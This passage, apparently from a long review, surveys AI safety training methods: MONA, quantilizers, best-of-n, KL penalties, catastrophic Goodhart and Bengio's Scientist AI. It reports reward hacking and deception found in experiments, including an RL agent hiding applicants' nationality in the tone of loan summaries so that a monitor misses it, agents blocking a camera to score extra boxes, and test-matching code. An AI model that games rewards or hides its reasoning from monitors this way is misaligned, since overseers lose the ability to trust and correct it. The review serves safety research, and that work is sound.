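Over five seeds, the MONA agent scored close to 0.4 and the ordinary RL agent scored well above that. In *MONA*, their blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the ordinary RL agent's score as near-perfect. Monitor penalties were negligible for both agents, staying below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

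To check the cause, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the decision that counted as correct. Under this change, the score of an agent that follows nationality perfectly would fall from 1 to −1, while the score of one that looks only at cash flow would stay at 0.4. The ordinary RL agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

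The ordinary RL agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a teacher, earned $355 a year more than she spent. Her summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when the application listed her as Welsh, but described her margin as extremely low and in need of careful consideration when it listed her as English. Someone who read only one of these summaries would see nothing about nationality.

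The monitor doesn't seem to have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score and so rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid nationality in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, and that this shaped what the agent learned through RL. The experiment shows that a monitor can miss hidden reasoning that ordinary RL has reinforced.

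The researchers also tested whether the hack really took two steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and letting it decide. Early in training, the untrained copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the summaries were simply swaying a reader that knew no code. Later, the agent did much better than the untrained copy, which suggests that the agent had learned both to write the code and to read it.

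### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a simple computer game that allows longer sequences of actions. On a four-by-four grid, an agent can push two boxes towards a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box falling in, or after 50 steps. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The researchers want it to push in one box, but it can also use a box to block the camera and then push both in. Even 50 steps subtract only half a point, so a second box always adds more to the score than the extra steps take away.

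To calculate approval, the researchers first computed the best strategy under a different reward, which gives a point for the first box and takes a point away for the second. They then scored each action by how well this strategy would do afterwards. In the main version, the agent was a table of values rather than a neural network, so they could set its optimisation horizon exactly. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera. Blocking became more common as the horizon grew.

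Farquhar and colleagues also added random noise to the approval to imitate a worse overseer. The agent then needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. The researchers could find those horizons because they knew what the hack was and could count how often it happened. A developer who faces an unknown hack has to guess which horizons avoid it, and the researchers recommend a conservative estimate.

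They repeated the comparison with a neural network and PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and averaged ten trials for each method. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from their published data. Ordinary RL ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA. Heath did not independently repeat the PPO training, so these figures confirm only what the published data contain.

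In another test, the network started with a strategy that always hacked, and MONA trained the hacking away. This makes it less likely that MONA succeeds only when the network never tries the hack. The camera results overall are clear partly because the approval came from someone who already knew the right answer. The experiments tested whether the training method works given good approval, but not whether an overseer could give good approval on a task that people don't fully understand.

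### Where the approval comes from

An overseer has many ways to judge whether a step is promising. Farquhar and colleagues list six, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this step. This is one of the safest methods, but it is very restrictive because the overseer has to be able to complete the plan.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on, without seeing what the AI does next. The paper's main experiments used approval of this kind, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it often to be the right choice.
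3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Traders might notice the code in a loan summary and bet on a high reward without mentioning the code, and the overseer would then approve the hack unknowingly.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator, or in reality, and bases the approval on the reward they get. The AI then has a reason to set up a hack and nudge the overseer into completing it.
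5. The AI finishes the task in the simulator, and the overseer judges the consequences. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary RL. An imperfect one at least rules out hacks that exploit features of the real world it leaves out.
6. The AI finishes the task in reality, and the overseer calculates the approval from the final reward as RL would. This is ordinary RL under another name.

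The kinds of approval in the list differ in how much they depend on results. To test whether that matters, Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment with the fourth kind. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent was still trained to optimize only one step ahead, but hacking came back. It learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and the fixed model responded to the tone without being trained to.

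This restriction is serious because checking results is the obvious way to improve an overseer's judgement, but it can be relaxed somewhat. In the discussion below the Farquhar and colleagues post, one of the developers recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. The developer thinks this would prevent many silly mistakes and should be safe. An overseer might still approve a wrong click while the agent books a restaurant, but would then see the wrong page and approve going back.

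The camera experiment used perfect approval, with or without noise, but a real developer would probably have to train a model to give approval. Heath tried this with two simple classifiers, programs that estimate the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour or to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it did what the researchers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

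That gap doesn't show how much imperfect approval hurts performance, because Heath's best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the published runs. Heath also used a different network and mostly ran each configuration once. The absence of hacking is also hard to interpret, because an agent that usually fails at the task may be too incompetent to block a camera. With more training, it might learn the task, the hack or both. Running perfect approval for 1,536 steps in Heath's set-up would help separate the effect of the overseer from that of the short training.

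### Strategies that look wrong to the overseer

In 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder. After the game, they understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because an overseer would not have seen its value in advance.

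This drawback comes from the same mechanism as the protection. Suppose an overseer gives a familiar step an approval of 0.6 and a strange one 0.3, while ordinary RL finds that the strange step leads to a reward of 0.9. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, the 0.9 means the strange step is better. In a task with a flawed reward, it might mean the step is brilliant or that it leads to a situation where the reward no longer measures what people want. MONA rejects the strange step either way, and developers need it only when they can't tell which is true.

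Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that Move 37 is a good example. When Lee returned to the board and saw AlphaGo's move, he thought hard about it and did not dismiss it. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to partly understand it. Filan thinks some of the opening moves that AI systems introduced are better examples, because a person may see the point only after following the game for another ten moves. An overseer who could look ten moves ahead might therefore approve many of them. Lindner agrees that a team of experts with time to debate a move could recognise more than a single player.

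The amount of capability lost depends on how much easier it is to recognise a good idea than to have one. Lindner often sees that a student's research proposal is excellent although he would not have thought of it, so he expects that MONA could train a research assistant much better than its overseer. He says MONA could be good enough for much of the benefit, including automated work on AI safety, but does not claim it could match everything a well-specified outcome reward might achieve. A MONA agent could also work at a speed and scale that people cannot, even if every step made sense to them.

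The experiments give little evidence about the size of this loss. MONA did better on the intended measure in the coding task, which looks like a negative alignment tax. But the researchers chose tasks in which ordinary RL would learn to hack, which gives MONA an advantage. On a task with a sound reward, there would be no hacking to prevent, and the overseer's mistakes would still limit MONA's performance.

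### Objections to short-sighted training

Well before MONA, Richard Ngo raised several objections in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) and the debate that followed it. One is that the method moves the hardest part of the work from the machine to the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary RL, the overseer can wait for the reply and reward the agent if the reply is good. The training algorithm then assigns credit to the email. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Ngo argued that when a task calls for new strategies, people don't know the value of individual actions, so rewarding results is much easier.

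Defenders replied that the overseer can be more capable than the agent being trained. For example, a person could judge each action after two AI systems have argued about it. This would be too slow for everyday use but might be practical during training, where the agent would learn to act quickly from the overseer's slow judgements. This reply also limits what the method can aim for, because an agent trained this way might surpass any human but still not its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues are more optimistic because they rely on evaluation being easier than generation.

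Another objection is that approval may bring back the incentives it is supposed to remove. To decide whether an action is promising, the overseer imagines the future and judges how good it looks, which amounts to calculating a reward in their head. Filan retells Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book. A reader approves the first paragraph because they can imagine the finished book selling well, but doesn't realise it will sell because it is effective propaganda. The reader then approves each step for leading to an outcome they have misjudged.

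Lindner accepts that such a strategy could score best even under myopic training, but he thinks training is unlikely to find it, because each step towards the hack would have to look at least as good to the overseer as honest work. Filan responds that this depends on what the overseer foresees. An overseer who doesn't notice that a step will lead to a high reward gives it no extra approval, and one who sees both the reward and the trick behind it disapproves. The problem arises when the overseer foresees the high reward but not how the AI will get it.

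Lindner struggles to think of realistic cases of this, apart from prediction markets. Filan offers one: the AI sets up a company or writes a program and tells it to pursue a target. The overseer can see that the target is sensible and that the company will probably reach it, but can't follow what the company will do. Businesses routinely delegate in this way, so the case does not seem far-fetched. A rule against approving such delegation would also be hard to write because, as Filan says, even talking to a friend can set another optimiser to work. Lindner calls this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and says it has no general answer yet.

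Ngo also argued that training a system short-sightedly need not produce a short-sighted system. Farquhar and colleagues concede in their post that an agent might reason about its own situation and choose a single action that commits its future selves to a goal it has picked up. MONA doesn't reward this, but agents that perform well in other ways may also be the kind that think of it. Carlsmith makes a related argument in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later. He thinks that training a model on short episodes to make it pursue long-term goals raises the chance of goals that extend beyond the episode, much as training on long episodes does. MONA's approval is meant to produce useful long-term behaviour, so the concern applies to MONA too.

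Defenders of myopic training do not dispute that a system trained this way may think about the distant future. They mainly argue that errors in approval are less dangerous than errors in a long-term reward. A small error in a long-term reward can make it worthwhile for an agent to seize resources or resist correction, since both help with almost any goal. An error in approval encourages these actions only if the overseer approves of them.

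### Single steps, and when to use MONA

In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. It can do this within a single step, so MONA does not protect against it. The researchers suppressed it with the penalty for long programs. Sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, is also a single-step hack. Letting the agent explain why its action is a good idea may help the overseer, but also gives the agent another way to mislead them.

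Farquhar and colleagues consider single-step hacks easier to catch, because one action offers fewer ways to deceive the overseer and usually has less effect on the world. This practical argument depends on the size of a step. An overseer can understand a single click but may struggle to say whether it helps. The judgement is more meaningful when the step is a complete program, but there is also more room to hide something. Steps have to be small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage, which might mean very small steps for a very capable system.

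A developer can also compromise by training the agent to look several steps ahead and asking for approval only of the situation at the end. This should generally make the agent more capable and give it more room for multi-step hacks, but neither effect is certain. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent with a short horizon can also carry out the first part of a long hack because that part happens to be rewarded immediately.

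The paper does not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Those systems did limited damage when they hacked their rewards, and developers could usually notice the problem and fix it, so the paper advises more monitoring first. It makes an exception when a developer can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all. It also warns against combining a monitor's score with full-length RL unless the developer is willing to accept hidden reasoning.

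The paper's evidence from language models comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. The team also tried a series of auctions, expecting ordinary RL, but not MONA, to teach two agents to collude. The agents experimented with collusion, including secret signals in their bids, but settled on honest bidding under both methods, so the experiment could not show whether MONA helps.

A reader of the post asked for tests on tasks not selected for hacking. The developers replied that they had tried more realistic settings at the start but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step RL to work on language models. They expected that this had since become easier, but the core team had moved on to other projects and hoped others would continue the work.

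To measure the loss of capability more directly, Filan suggested training a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, and seeing how far the first program surpasses the second. Winning at Go has an exact definition, so reward hacking could not explain a gap between the MONA-trained program and one trained by ordinary RL.

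## Limiting how far a system departs from familiar behaviour

While MONA depends on an overseer who can recognise a good step, another group of methods depends on a record of how people usually behave. The designer starts from a trusted distribution of behaviour, which gives each possible action a probability, and limits how far the system can improve on it. If people almost never do something catastrophic, a system that stays close to their behaviour should rarely do it either. The protection depends on how the designer measures closeness, and one widely used measure gives only weak protection against rare disasters.

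### Imitating people

In imitation learning, a system learns to act as people would by training on examples of what they did. A base model does this for text. Pure imitation involves no reward that the system could hack, but the system learns people's mistakes along with their skills. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), a theoretical study, assumes that the expert who provides the examples already performs almost as well as possible.

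An imitator can still outperform every person it learned from. Suppose three doctors each diagnose 70% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. A system that copies a randomly chosen doctor is also right 70% of the time, while one that gives the majority's answer is right 78% of the time. An imitator might also combine knowledge that no single doctor has, and work much faster. None of this corrects the mistakes that result when all three doctors have learned the same wrong rule.

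A system that imitates people copies their aims too. If one mortgage broker in a hundred falsifies applications, a faithful imitator of brokers falsifies one in a hundred, and probably more in situations where brokers are tempted. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, therefore assume only that the people being imitated avoid the particular outcomes the designer wants to prevent. It is reasonable to assume that brokers won't sabotage a power grid, but not that they won't commit fraud.

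### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a way to improve on human behaviour by a controlled amount. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it works. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks the actions by how well they are expected to serve the goal. It then chooses at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution, with each action's chance proportional to its original probability.

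Each action that survives the cut becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. (An action that straddles the cut gains less.) If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses action *a*, then

*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*) / *q*.

Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that *a* causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

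Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*).

So the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the harm from acting as people do. This holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or why.

Suppose people cause a catastrophe once in a million actions and *q* is 0.01. The quantilizer's risk is then at most one in ten thousand per action, so the expected number of catastrophes over ten thousand actions is at most one. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is up to 63%, compared with 1% for people who take the same number of actions. The risk per action reaches one in ten thousand only if all the catastrophic actions rank in the top 1%. If harm is unrelated to rank, the risk stays at one in a million.

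The bound guarantees very little when harm is already common. If 1% of brokers falsify applications and sell the most loans by doing so, the top 1% by sales could all be fraudsters. The bound allows this because 100 times 1% is 100%.

No other method can achieve more of the goal than a quantilizer while guaranteeing the same limit for every possible kind of harm. All the harm might come from a single action, so any method with this guarantee has to keep each action's probability to at most 1/*q* times its base probability. Within that constraint, a method achieves the most by raising the highest-ranked actions to the limit and dropping the rest, as a quantilizer does.

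Taylor's proposal also answers an old worry that a system which settles for good enough might build an unrestrained optimiser to do its work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very rare in the base distribution. This reply is more convincing for a system based on the behaviour of shop assistants than for one based on that of AI researchers, whose work includes building optimisers.

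Long tasks are a bigger problem. The calculation for ten thousand actions assumed that each action carries a separate risk. When the harm comes from a combination of actions, the increases in each action's probability multiply. A system that chooses from the better half of actions at each of 20 steps may follow a particular sequence about a million times as often as people would. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but the designer then has to compare them before the system acts. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions over many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the harm from the others.

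### How performance changes with *q*

At *q* = 1, a quantilizer purely imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it picks the best action that people ever take. The table shows results for values in between, assuming that the quality of human actions follows a normal distribution, the ranking is perfect, and people cause a catastrophe once in a million actions. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the human average.

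| *q* | Average quality | Highest possible risk per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |

With each row, the possible risk grows tenfold and quality improves by less than in the row before. On these assumptions, a designer gets most of the benefit from a fairly mild *q*. The exception would be work where a few attempts are worth far more than the rest, as may be true of scientific ideas.

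There are few measurements of real quantilizers. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) used three simple games, each with human demonstrations and a reward that did not match what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the reward measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained by ordinary RL leaned forward and fell over. To approximate a quantilizer, Carey trained a network to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest rewards.

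Quantilizers beat RL in all three games by the true measure. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Lack of data may partly explain the worse results, since the top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 examples for the robot but about four for the pinball game.

Carey's theoretical results suggest another reason why imitation can outperform a quantilizer. The quantilizer's guarantee is useful when the reward may overlook harms but misses only limited benefits. Suppose a hospital ranks doctors by how many patients they see, and the slow doctors might be the ones who catch rare diseases. A quantilizer would copy only the fast doctors, losing those diagnoses while keeping any harm the fast doctors do.

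Nobody has a standard way to build a quantilizer into a large model. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train one is an open problem. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling *N* actions and taking the best as a shortcut that is almost as good.

### Taking the best of *n*

This shortcut, best-of-*n* selection, is the repeated sampling that can make up for a base model's weaker performance. It also works as a constraint. It can return a given action only if that action is among the *n* draws, which happens with at most *n* times the action's base probability. Expected harm is therefore at most *n* times the base level, so best-of-100 has the same upper limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

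The gains are also similar. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 log *n*) on this average for *n* draws, so even the best of 10,000 draws averages at most about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show why filtering out unsafe answers first may not keep the risk far below the ceiling. They analysed a system in which a safety model rejects some responses and a reward model picks the best of those that remain. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than any safe response. The system then returns an unsafe response whenever it draws one of these, which happens 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of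 the time with 500. The filter may still look excellent on average, because it makes this mistake on only one response in a hundred. In their experiments with language models, the unsafe responses that passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe candidate as the number of draws grew, and this drove the rise in unsafe selections.

They also derive a limit that doesn't depend on the number of draws. It restricts the chi-squared divergence, which measures how strongly the final choice concentrates on particular responses compared with everything that passed the filter. If 1% of what passed is unsafe and the divergence is at most 1, the system returns an unsafe response no more than about 11% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 has a divergence of exactly 1, but it can at most double the risk, to 2%, because it limits how much the probability of each response can increase,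 while the divergence limits only an average. Neither method can remove the unsafe responses that the filter let through.

### Penalties on average divergence

The most familiar constraint of this type comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to score highly on it. To stop the model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty and maximise

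E[*U*] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*a*) log( π(*a*) / π₀(*a*) ).

Here *U* is the reward, π the model in training, π₀ the base model, and β the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely π is than π₀ to take an action, averaged over the actions π takes. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

If the base model never takes an action, the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the new model takes it at all. For actions that are merely rare, the penalty is mild. Suppose a disaster has a base probability of one in a million and training raises it to one in a hundred, leaving everything else in proportion. The divergence is

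0.01 × log(10,000) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.08 nats.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) cites an upper limit of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* on the divergence of best-of-*n*, which is 0.19 nats for two draws. Best-of-2 can therefore have more than twice the divergence of the model in the example, although it can at most double the risk of disaster and that model increases it ten-thousandfold. Wahi likewise argues that distance from the base model cannot be used to rank methods by how vulnerable they are.

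Limits based on other averages can be worse. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. An optimiser under that limit moves as much probability as it can to the highest-reward actions, including ones that the base model would never take.

### Rewards with extreme errors

A system can also diverge only slightly from familiar behaviour and still fail to improve at all. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into the true value of a response and an error. The result depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

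Suppose the base model's chance of producing a response with a reward error above *t* is 1/*t*³. A trained model could produce errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, which would add at least 10 to the average reward with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. Errors above a million in only one response in 100,000 would add just as much, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. The larger the errors, the less divergence is needed for the same gain. Some models can therefore get an enormous average reward with almost no divergence, while their responses are no more valuable than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

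Training wouldn't necessarily find such a model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also seem safer than this. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 responses from a chat model, and most of the evidence pointed to light tails. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these in 1% of responses would have required a departure of over 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

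In theory, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty improves the responses without limit. But in earlier experiments with real reward models, Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually fell as optimisation continued. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, because text that a reward model overrates tends to be bad for other reasons.

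A developer can rule out extreme errors by capping the reward. The pass-or-fail rewards that DeepSeek used for mathematics already have a cap, although a model can still hack them. In other settings a cap distorts the goal. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, and a trading agent with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### When the trusted behaviour is itself a prediction

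All these limits compare the system with a base distribution, which in practice is a model's prediction of what people would do. That prediction can be wrong in exactly the cases that are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues show that if people never take an action but the model gives it a small probability, a system that copies the model has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the people.

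They argue that even an ideal predictor has to make such errors, for this reason:

1. Some event has never happened in the training data, so the predictor has no examples of what people do after it.
2. Consider the hypothesis that people behave normally until that event and then pursue maximum reward by any means. So far it has made the same predictions as the truth, so no data can count against it.
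3. A careful predictor gives simpler hypotheses more weight. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, this hypothesis gets roughly a millionth of the weight of the normal one.
4. An agent that wants the reward can wait for the event and then act on that hypothesis. It pays about 20 bits of divergence, or 14 nats, once. After that, the predictor expects the ruthless behaviour to continue, so continuing it costs almost nothing.

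More training data helps very little. It rules out the simplest unprecedented events, but others always remain, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly as data is added.

They looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could diverge from Mixtral's own predictions by up to 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agent used much of its 20 nats at the start and very little afterwards. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time.

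A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a student with repeated silence. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. When the researchers lengthened conversations without raising the budget, the silences were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower.

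The harm in this experiment was a rude teacher. The experiment also does not establish that high-reward strategies are generally simple, which is part of the argument. It does support the claim that an optimiser can find simple, inhuman behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out, and can keep behaving that way with little penalty.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor. It keeps every hypothesis that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action 20%, 10% and 0%, the predictor gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this predictor is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people themselves. In the theory, requests for help also become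 rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such a predictor for a large model, so nobody has measured how often it would ask for help or how much work it would finish.

### Where familiar behaviour is good enough

The inequality that limits how often a quantilizer takes disastrous actions also limits how often it takes excellent ones. If people would take a brilliant action once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes it at most once in ten million. If people would never take an action, the quantilizer never takes it either, whatever the value of *q*.

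Best-of-*n* has the same weakness. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of draws it needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the chance of a right answer. Each extra draw also raises the maximum risk of harm. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a 95% chance of seeing a success takes about 30,000 draws. If each draw has a one-in-a-million risk of harm, the risk for each use could then be up to 3%. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) finds that on hard questions, when good answers are rare and *n* is too small to find them, more draws raise the chance of accepting a bad answer.

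The substitution claim is therefore most plausible for tasks where people do good work much more often than they cause disasters. Drafting contracts, tutoring and routine programming probably qualify. If a tenth of human attempts are good enough and the ranking puts them at the top, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could do the job with at most ten times the ordinary human risk. That would be enough to meet a fixed standard, but the quantilizer is unlikely to outperform a system that can use strategies nobody has thought of.

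Unprecedented results often consist of ordinary steps. A new proof may contain no line that would surprise a mathematician, so a system could stay close to human behaviour at each step and still produce a new result. This is probably the best hope for using these methods on difficult work. But a harmful plan can also consist of ordinary steps, and the increases in risk permitted at each step multiply together.

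Another reply is to start from something better than average human behaviour, such as the work of expert teams. This raises quality without lowering *q*, provided the experts are also careful and there are enough examples to learn from. Cohen and colleagues think their pessimistic version could reach "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but concede that it doesn't provide a way to reach the very best performance.

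The constraint also has to stay in place once the system is in use. Both *q* and *n* are numbers in a program, which anyone who wants slightly better results can change in seconds. Developers can also shift a system's behaviour without changing the model or the number of draws. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic edit to the instructions raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because it adopted vocabulary that the automated judge rated more highly. The system became no more precise at finding defects. Limiting the length of such edits would not have limited their effect, since one line of instructions can change behaviour more than a page can.

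## Predictors that are given no goals

A system that stays close to human behaviour also stays close to human aims. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, thinks these inherited aims are partly why current AI is hazardous. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he argues that reinforcement learning adds more goals, because it makes a model behave as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so Bengio expects this kind of misbehaviour to get worse as models improve.

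His alternative is a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it a Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. They propose three uses for it.

Predictors that are given no goals could have three uses. The first is to help scientists, for example in choosing experiments. Suppose either a virus or a faulty gene might cause a disease. The predictor estimates that a blood test would come back positive 90% of the time if the virus is responsible and 10% if the gene is, while a scan would come back positive about half the time in both cases. Ordinary code can work out from these probabilities that the blood test is the more informative experiment, without an agent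 trained by reinforcement learning. The second use is to act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. The third is to help researchers build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses people, more safely. Bengio and colleagues consider it particularly dangerous to use agents for that work.

An AI that only answers questions is often called an oracle, and the idea is much older than Scientist AI. According to *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that isolating an oracle offers little protection if its aims conflict with its users' aims, because people act on its answers. Earlier researchers mostly asked how to contain a finished superintelligence. Bengio's group instead wants to train the system in isolation, in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop preferences.

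### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal mathematically. It focuses on the proposal's core component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

Before training, a process called epistemic contextualisation marks every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. Almost everything else is a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the data would record that Company X stated its product is safe, not that the product is safe. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true record that someone said it.

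Suppose that 80% of such products are safe, and that companies call their product safe 99% of the time when it is and 90% of the time when it isn't. A company's statement that its product is safe raises the probability of safety only from 80% to about 81%. If an independent laboratory passes 95% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones, a pass raises the probability further, to about 95%. A model that imitates company statements would produce equally confident claims of safety before and after the laboratory's test.

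Outside mathematics and experimental science, most text consists of claims, so the Predictor might get little practice at judging what is true. The design therefore requires that whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the claim. The Predictor has to assign a probability to that statement, and training adjusts the probability according to how well the statement helps explain the evidence.

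One worry is that "X is true" could come to mean something like "people accept X" to the predictor. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain many different records, including measurements, translations and contradictory claims, so treating the statement as a fact about the world should compress the data better. This is convincing for claims about batteries, which laboratories can test. It is less convincing where the only evidence is what people say, because if everyone repeats the same mistake and nobody has measured anything, both meanings fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues treat their claim as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated. They also don't guarantee that the predictor would find the truth about morality.

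The rest of the design depends on contextualisation, which has no finished algorithm yet. The paper lists what the process must achieve but does not specify how to do it for the vast amount of text a competitive model would need.

### Approximating a posterior

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which is what one should believe after combining initial beliefs with the evidence:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

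Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context, and *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records. The prior, *P*₀, gives the probabilities before any data arrive. It covers an enormous range of causal models of the world, written as programs, and favours those with short descriptions. Nobody can compute the posterior *P*ₙ exactly, so training adjusts the Predictor's answers *Q*(*y* | *x*) to minimise an objective *J*, which is zero only when *Q* equals *P*ₙ for every question.

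Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, meaning that they depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, and not on the effects the answers would have. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong, because the data are limited or the prior is poor.

A second component, the Explainer, helps with harder questions. It proposes sets of statements that might be relevant to the answer, the Predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and the system averages over several sets. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch. A chain of thought has a similar purpose, but each of the Explainer's steps is a statement, and someone can query its probability separately.

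The 2025 proposal claims that a Scientist AI would become both safer and more accurate with more computing power, because the training objective has only one best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. The claim depends on that solution being safe and on real training approaching it. Nobody can calculate the posterior that *J* compares the network with, so the comparison must be indirect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) mentions GFlowNets, networks that learn to sample theories in proportion to their weight, as a possible method for the long-term version. Whether this would work at the size of today's largest models is an open engineering problem.

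### Training that ignores consequences

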